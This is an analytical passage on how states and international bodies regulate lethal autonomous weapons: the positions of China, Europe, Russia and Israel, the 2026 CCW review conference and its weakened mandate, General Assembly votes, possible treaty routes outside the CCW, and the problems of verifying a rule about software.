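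*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, quotes researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the UN experts' group. The delegates did not think the definition was narrow, because they expected technology to soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may be right about the definition's second feature, but a weapon with no human oversight would still escape the ban if it could tell a tank from a bus.

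To count as *acceptable*, a weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". From 2:08, the jammed munition does not meet this definition, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Taken literally, China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter than the American directive, which allows some weapons to continue operating without a link. But the paper lets each country decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons, and it does not propose banning weapons that fit neither category.

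The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, finds that China kept the five-part test unchanged through the 2025 talks. Mako thinks the test leaves room for many weapons that China is developing, particularly ones that a person supervises without approving each target. China supports a treaty, but in 2024 it said negotiations should begin only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope.

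A November 2025 white paper on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to stay under human control. China's *Working paper* (2025), from the same month, supports "substantive progress as soon as possible" in the UN talks but offers no new definition. China does not appear to have published binding instructions to its own forces comparable to JSP 936. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons, but Mako notes that it reveals very little about how it does so.

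Germany, the Netherlands and five other European states also proposed dividing weapons into two groups in 2022, but with fewer conditions for a ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This ban would apply even if the weapons were not indiscriminate and could not learn. Other weapons with autonomous functions would need appropriate human control and measures to reduce risk.

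Even this ban would probably not cover the jammed munition. A commander in a responsible chain of command launched it with clear limits, so it isn't *completely* outside human control. The European proposal would deal with the munition mainly through regulation, where the main question is what counts as "appropriate" control. Germany and the Netherlands returned to that question in 2025, when they submitted a working paper on the "human element" with nine other states.

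Neither country has put its position into law. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to reject lethal weapons that are entirely beyond human control, but the agreement was a political deal between parties, and the coalition collapsed in 2024.

### Russia's case for existing law

Russia argues that states don't need new rules because the law of armed conflict, including the duty to review new weapons, already applies to autonomous weapons. In its submission for the UN report in 2024, it saw no "convincing reasons" for new bans or restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons can make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened operators.

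Russia is right that an attack on a market is illegal whether a pilot or a program selects the target. Its argument is weakest on weapons reviews, because other states cannot check what Russia's lawyers examined. Russia also opposes a universal mandatory procedure for these reviews.

Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is also very narrow. It covers "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Loitering munitions, one of the most common kinds of weapon in the debate, are arguably ordnance because they explode on their targets, so the definition could exclude them. It might also exclude a reusable drone if a soldier entered the coordinates of its search area, since that could count as involvement. Yet the words "support missions" could include an unarmed robot that carries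 supplies.

Russia opposes new rules but calls human control an important limit. It thinks a weapon's control system should allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to change the weapon's mode or switch it off. The upper-level system could be another computer. Russia also lists better reliability, limits on targets and area, testing, and supervision of the factory as ways to exercise control. Some of these would make a weapon safer, but improving reliability does not involve a human in the decision to attack.

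The same submission recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can stop a mission in an emergency, but only as one of the measures that "could be effective". Russia insists that each state choose its own forms of control. If Russia made such monitoring compulsory for its own forces, the rule would be stricter than the American directive.

Russia is more definite about responsibility. It holds that the official who assigns a mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for it, and must know enough about the system to plan its use properly. Developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions under international law. Under this approach, the colonel would be the first person held responsible for the bus attack described earlier, though Russia doesn't explain how a court would prove intent or knowledge.

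In 2025 the Russian Federation told the UN that its armed forces had adopted a "Concept of Activities" on AI weapons in 2022. It also claimed that Russian legislation "fully provides for" the principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW parties approved in 2019. SIPRI notes that these include the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Russia named no statute and did not say what the 2022 concept requires of a commander, so outsiders cannot tell whether the concept works like Directive 3000.09 or is mainly a plan for buying more AI.

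In its latest statement, a June 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) called discussion of restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, including "AI" itself. It also rejected explainability and traceability as subjective, non-legal ideas. Russia considers existing law sufficient, but an investigator would need some record of what a weapon selected and why before applying that law. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia regards accountability as a matter for each state's discretion.

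### Israel's commanders and manufacturers

As far as outsiders can tell, Israel has not published a policy on autonomous weapons comparable to the American directive or JSP 936. Its official statements are brief. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Israel wrote that such weapons may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations. A year later, it called AI a concept open to a range of interpretations that states may refine over time.

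An article in *JUSTICE* (2026), the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, describes how the Israeli military approves targets. Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a "Target Room", and only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The article presents this as a foundational principle that AI has not changed.

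The principle is clearest for a planned strike on a building and less clear for the Harpy, a munition that hunts radars. A commander decides to launch the Harpy, but if there are two radars in its search area, the munition selects which one to attack. Israel could reasonably argue that the launch is the final decision to use force, but the principle would then allow autonomous selection of targets and differ little from the American position.

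Israeli manufacturers generally advertise stricter human control. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* reports that they present systems with autonomous functions as having a human in the loop, with an operator who decides whether to attack and can abort. Three companies dominate the industry, and the state owns two of them. Product descriptions do not bind soldiers, however, and an army can use a weapon in a different mode from the one advertised.

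According to *JUSTICE*, Israel has also not adopted procedures for reviewing new weapons, unlike the United States, which is likewise outside Additional Protocol I. Many other states have accepted this check. Israeli military lawyers can still examine a planned strike, as they do in the Target Room, but that does not test in advance whether a munition can recognize a radar beside an apartment block. A lawyer who looks at one target cannot easily discover a fault that affects all targets.

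### National and European texts compared

| State or body | Instrument | Legal force | Weapons covered | Human role | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Binding law | None used exclusively for military purposes | No requirement for weapons | Nobody, for weapons |
| European Union | European Defence Fund regulation, 2021 | Binding law on grants | Lethal autonomous weapons for strikes against humans | Meaningful human control must be possible | European Commission, when it awards grants |
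| Britain | JSP 936, 2024 | Internal ministry rules | Military AI generally, including decision support | Context-appropriate involvement, live or set beforehand | Senior officers and officials in the ministry |
| Japan | Defence ministry guidelines, 2025 | Internal ministry rules | Equipment with AI, during research and development | Human involvement and clear responsibility | Ministry reviewers |
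| Belgium | Parliamentary resolution, 2018 | Political request | "Killer robots", without a settled definition | Belgian forces should never use them | Parliament, through political pressure |
| European Parliament | Resolution, 2018 | Political request | Weapons without meaningful control over individual targets | Meaningful control, including during deployment | Nobody with power over national forces |
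| China | Working paper, 2022 | Diplomatic position | Ban on weapons with all five features | Other weapons should stay under human control | Each state |
| Germany and the Netherlands | Joint proposal, 2022; paper on the human element, 2025 | Diplomatic position | Ban on weapons completely outside human control; rules for others | Appropriate human control | Each state, unless a treaty provides otherwise |
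| Russia | UN submissions, 2024 and 2025; working paper, 2026 | Diplomatic position | Fully autonomous systems, excluding ordnance | Human control, in forms each state chooses | Each state |
| Israel | UN submissions, 2024 and 2025; described military practice | Diplomatic position and internal practice | No published definition in policy | A commander makes the final decision to use force | The military itself |

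## How states negotiate international rules

Britain can change its rules on military AI, and Russia can change its definition of human control, without any other government's consent. A treaty is harder to change, which is why many states want one on autonomous weapons. They have pursued it mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single government can block an agreement.

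### How the CCW makes rules

The main text of the CCW, which dates from 1980, covers general matters such as how to join and leave. A state that joins must also accept at least two of the five protocols on particular weapons, but does not have to accept the others. In May 2026 the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, about 17 fewer than the convention, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

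A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. If the parties adopted a sixth protocol limiting how long loitering munitions may search for a target, the US Army could keep using its munitions under existing law until the United States joined. Joining would require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

A government that dislikes a protocol can therefore stay out of it. It may still want to stop other states from adopting one, because a protocol can also affect states that don't join. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in some joint operations, and banks might stop lending to manufacturers. If enough states followed the rule for long enough, courts might treat it as customary law.

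The consensus rule lets it do so. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years, according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The 2025 annual meeting lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

### From informal talks to a set of elements

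In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called on states to pause the development of lethal autonomous robots. That November the CCW parties agreed to discuss the subject informally, and they did so each spring from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, as the CCW's *Final report* (2025) records. Despite the group's name, most of its members are diplomats who speak for their governments.

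In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They cover human responsibility, weapons reviews, the law of armed conflict, hacking, theft by terrorists and the protection of civilian technology. One principle is that the weapons should not be described as if they were human. The principle on human involvement is the vaguest, since under it interaction between people and machines "may take various forms". Russia and the United States could both accept the list because it required them to do almost nothing new.

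Many states wanted treaty negotiations at the next review conference, in December 2021, but Russia and the United States were among those that refused. The conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a list of advice.

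The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected these elements in the rolling text. He worked on the understanding, stated in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 version, that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a settled paragraph until the end. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

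On the last day of the group's final session, 4 September 2026, diplomats still doubted that it would agree on anything, because the United States and Russia opposed the draft (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted a report that day, but only after the two countries had removed or weakened provisions with wide support, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The ICRC later told the parties that the group had mostly confirmed general principles and had not agreed on the content of any ban. The report did not include a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably, although many states supported one, according to 日本時事新聞. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is a legal commentary on the group's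 definition.

### Rival plans for the review conference

The group's mandate had run out, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what would follow it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to begin negotiating a treaty before the end of the year.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, in three sessions. The negotiators would have had to deliver a draft protocol to that year's meeting of the parties. The seven states did not list the weapons they wanted to ban. They argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements during the negotiations, because another round of discussion would only repeat the previous one.

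Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference committee on the subject, circulated a slower plan on 23 October. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, kept calling for the one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol.

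The United States responded on 4 November by proposing a non-binding text. It argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and carry it out without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
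|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American argument about speed is weaker than it seems, because the United States also proposed the slowest timetable. The blinding laser protocol took effect 33 months after its adoption in October 1995. If the parties had adopted the seven states' protocol in November 2027 and ratified it at the same pace, it would have taken effect in August 2030, only about eight months after the first version of the American text. The argument about revision is stronger, because parties to a protocol must agree on an amendment and then ratify it, which can take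 years, and drones change much faster than that.

Russia did not want negotiations at all. Before the conference it had made clear that it preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

### The week in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday of the November conference. It had also blocked the expert group's agenda in March 2022, and the group then had to meet informally. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, failed to carry out its formal review of how the convention was working, and dropped the opening part of its final declaration.

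A clear majority nevertheless supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, according to Løvold. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

Other counts of support are higher or lower because they measure different things. Campaigners cite 130 countries that have at some point signalled support for a treaty, including in statements made elsewhere. The group of more than 70 had endorsed a specific text as a basis for negotiation, which is a firmer commitment. The figure of 98 is probably the best guide to opinion among the states present, although some of them may have been open to a treaty without being willing to work hard for one.

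By Thursday evening, other delegations had put the main parts of Schialer's plan in square brackets, which mark text that somebody disputes. The bargaining then moved behind closed doors and ran through Friday night into Saturday. The supporters of a treaty gave up their wording piece by piece:

- On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", although hardly anybody seemed to know what that was.
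- Later versions proposed a plain protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". The presumption soon disappeared too.
- At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three it read "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

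Løvold reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it was also convenient, because the other delegations could not argue with officials who were not in the room. The United States and Israel had also opposed a stronger text, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

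### What the new mandate allows

The conference endorsed the elements that the experts had adopted in September and told the group to turn them into an instrument. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of the law of armed conflict apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group must also consider whether states need to codify or develop the law further. In its 2028 report, it must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

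The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the night's bargaining suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Supporters of a protocol lost more by giving up the word "protocol" and the reference to prohibitions, because the group could now fulfil its mandate by restating existing law.

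Negotiations can still produce a treaty when their mandate leaves the legal form open. In 2002 the CCW parties told an earlier group of experts to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. A year later they adopted it as a binding protocol, the last one the CCW has produced. But that protocol mostly concerned clearing up after the fighting and did little to limit which weapons an army could use. Russia and the United States have much stronger reasons to resist limits on autonomous weapons than they had to resist that protocol.

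They will also have several chances to do so, because the group needs consensus on the text of the instrument and again on its recommendation about legal form, and the parties need consensus to adopt the result in 2028. The same rule gives the other side some power, because Austria or Brazil could reject a text that it considered too weak. If both sides used their vetoes, the talks would end without an agreement.

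The group also has little time. It will meet for ten days a year, which gives it 20 days before its report. The seven states wanted 25 days in 2027 alone. The first meeting will run from 1 to 5 March 2027. Cost does not seem to be the reason for the short sessions, since the estimate for ten days of meetings is only $348,700.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told AP that one could call the glass half full or half empty. The Swiss view has some support, because the group may now draft a whole instrument, while its earlier mandates covered only possible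 measures and then elements. But the September report shows that such a text tends to be weakened on the last night of talks.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, where all 193 members can vote on disarmament, considers a resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions on each year's main resolution on lethal autonomous weapons.

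| Year | Committee vote | Final vote | Against in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Usually in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has hardly changed in four years, while the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General. The latest, which the committee approved on 29 October 2026, calls on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The most important new opponent is the United States, which voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and has voted against them since President Trump returned to office. China abstained in October.

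The 163 governments that voted for the latest resolution do not necessarily all support a treaty. The resolution refers to "an instrument", so a government that wanted only guidelines could support it. It is also non-binding, so voting for it commits a government to very little. Three weeks after the vote, the CCW parties declined to use the word "negotiations".

### Political declarations

Governments have also made voluntary promises about military AI outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched its Political Declaration there. States that endorse it promise measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed,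 though China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Governments can write a voluntary text quickly, and it can cover software that the CCW's definition leaves out, but these results suggest that even voluntary promises are difficult for the major powers.

### A treaty outside the CCW

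Supporters of a treaty have negotiated outside the CCW twice before. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning anti-personnel mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited any willing government to sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 states did so 14 months later. The negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote, so they could refuse an exception that the United States wanted for its mines in Korea.

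Negotiations on cluster munitions followed a similar course. In November 2006, the CCW parties would not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway gathered the states that wanted one. They adopted a treaty at a conference in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008 (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Final Document*, 2008). The CCW parties later tried to produce a weaker protocol that the large producers could accept. That attempt failed in 2011, partly because many states that had joined the stricter treaty would not approve the protocol.

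Both treaties came quickly and are far stricter than anything the CCW had offered. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither. Supporters argue that a ban can influence states that never sign it, because the weapon becomes embarrassing to use, sell or finance. The American company Textron, for example, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. The war in Ukraine has shown how weak this influence can be. Russia has used both kinds of weapon there on a large scale, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

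Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate by treaty than anti-personnel mines. By the 1990s many officers thought mines were of limited use, whereas armies expect autonomy to become more valuable as jamming spreads. The United States, China and Russia also account for more than half of the world's military spending. 日本時事新聞 notes that if Japan joined a protocol that China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out of, the rules would bind Japan but not its neighbours' weapons. The same would be true of a separate treaty.

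A treaty could have some effect even if Russia did not join. Much of the equipment in a modern drone comes from companies in many countries, and a treaty could forbid its parties to supply parts or help with a banned weapon. It would also settle a definition, which national parliaments have lacked. If it bound Germany, Brazil and Japan, for example, it would limit what many armies may do. It would do little for people within range of Russian weapons unless Russia eventually felt some pressure to follow it.

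Public pressure helped the landmine campaign. In a survey published in October by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported international control of AI weapons. Polls like this show that a treaty would be popular, but not whether voters would still want it if they thought an enemy would ignore it.

States that want to avoid the CCW's consensus rule could ask the General Assembly to call a conference that decides by majority. In 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, but no nuclear power was among them. The Arms Trade Treaty may be a more useful model. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its sponsors took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with the United States in favour.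 If the experts finish a good text by 2028 and one or two governments block it, the others could also take it to the General Assembly.

The CCW itself contains another option. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The 98 states would be more than enough, provided that most of them are parties and would agree in writing. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia would certainly argue that it kept its veto. The route could still force a negotiation to begin, which the review conference did not do.

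Governments could take part in the 2027 and 2028 sessions while preparing a separate conference in case the talks fail. A serious alternative might make opponents more flexible, because they could lose their influence over the text, but it might also persuade them to stop taking part.

### Checking a rule about software

Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, often in front of observers. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can take and test samples. The CCW has no inspectors, and it is unclear what an inspector would look for in an autonomous weapon.

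A treaty requiring a person to approve every target would be hard to verify by inspecting weapons. A loitering munition that waits for an operator's approval needs the same camera, processor, radio and warhead as one that attacks by itself, and the difference may be one setting in the software.

The inspector could ask to examine the software on a random sample of the drones. If 1 per cent of a large stock had a forbidden mode, checking 299 drones would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had it, by the same arithmetic as for error-free trials. But, as with nuclear command systems, the army could change the software the day after the inspection and would want to keep its code secret.

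An attack also leaves little evidence of whether a person chose the target. The wreckage of a munition that chose its own target looks much like that of one steered by a person. Another army might notice that no radio signal reached the drone before it struck, but that would prove little, since an operator could have approved the target earlier or controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

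In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance without revealing secrets. A weapon's control system would record each attack, including the video and the operator's commands. The army would keep the record but send an international body a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. The hash reveals nothing about the video, but changing a single frame would produce a different hash. If somebody later accused the army of letting software choose a target, the army could show investigators the original record, and they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since the attack.

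This would catch an army that invented its evidence afterwards, but not one that left some attacks unrecorded or told a soldier to press a button for every target the software proposed. It would also work badly for a munition that has lost its communications link, because the recorder may be destroyed along with the target.

Limits on hardware would be easier to check. A treaty could restrict how long a munition can stay in the air, and an inspector could estimate that from its fuel tank or battery. But the limit would also apply to munitions under close human control, so armies would lose useful capabilities that the treaty was not meant to restrict.

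A rule can work without inspectors if states have little reason to break it. The blinding laser protocol has no verification system, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely, probably because they add little to what a rifle can do. The treaty banning biological weapons also has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for twenty years after signing it. Autonomous weapons are closer to biological weapons than to blinding lasers, because a drone that can keep searching when its radio is jammed would be useful throughout a war, and a government could hide that ability much more easily than it could hide a laboratory.
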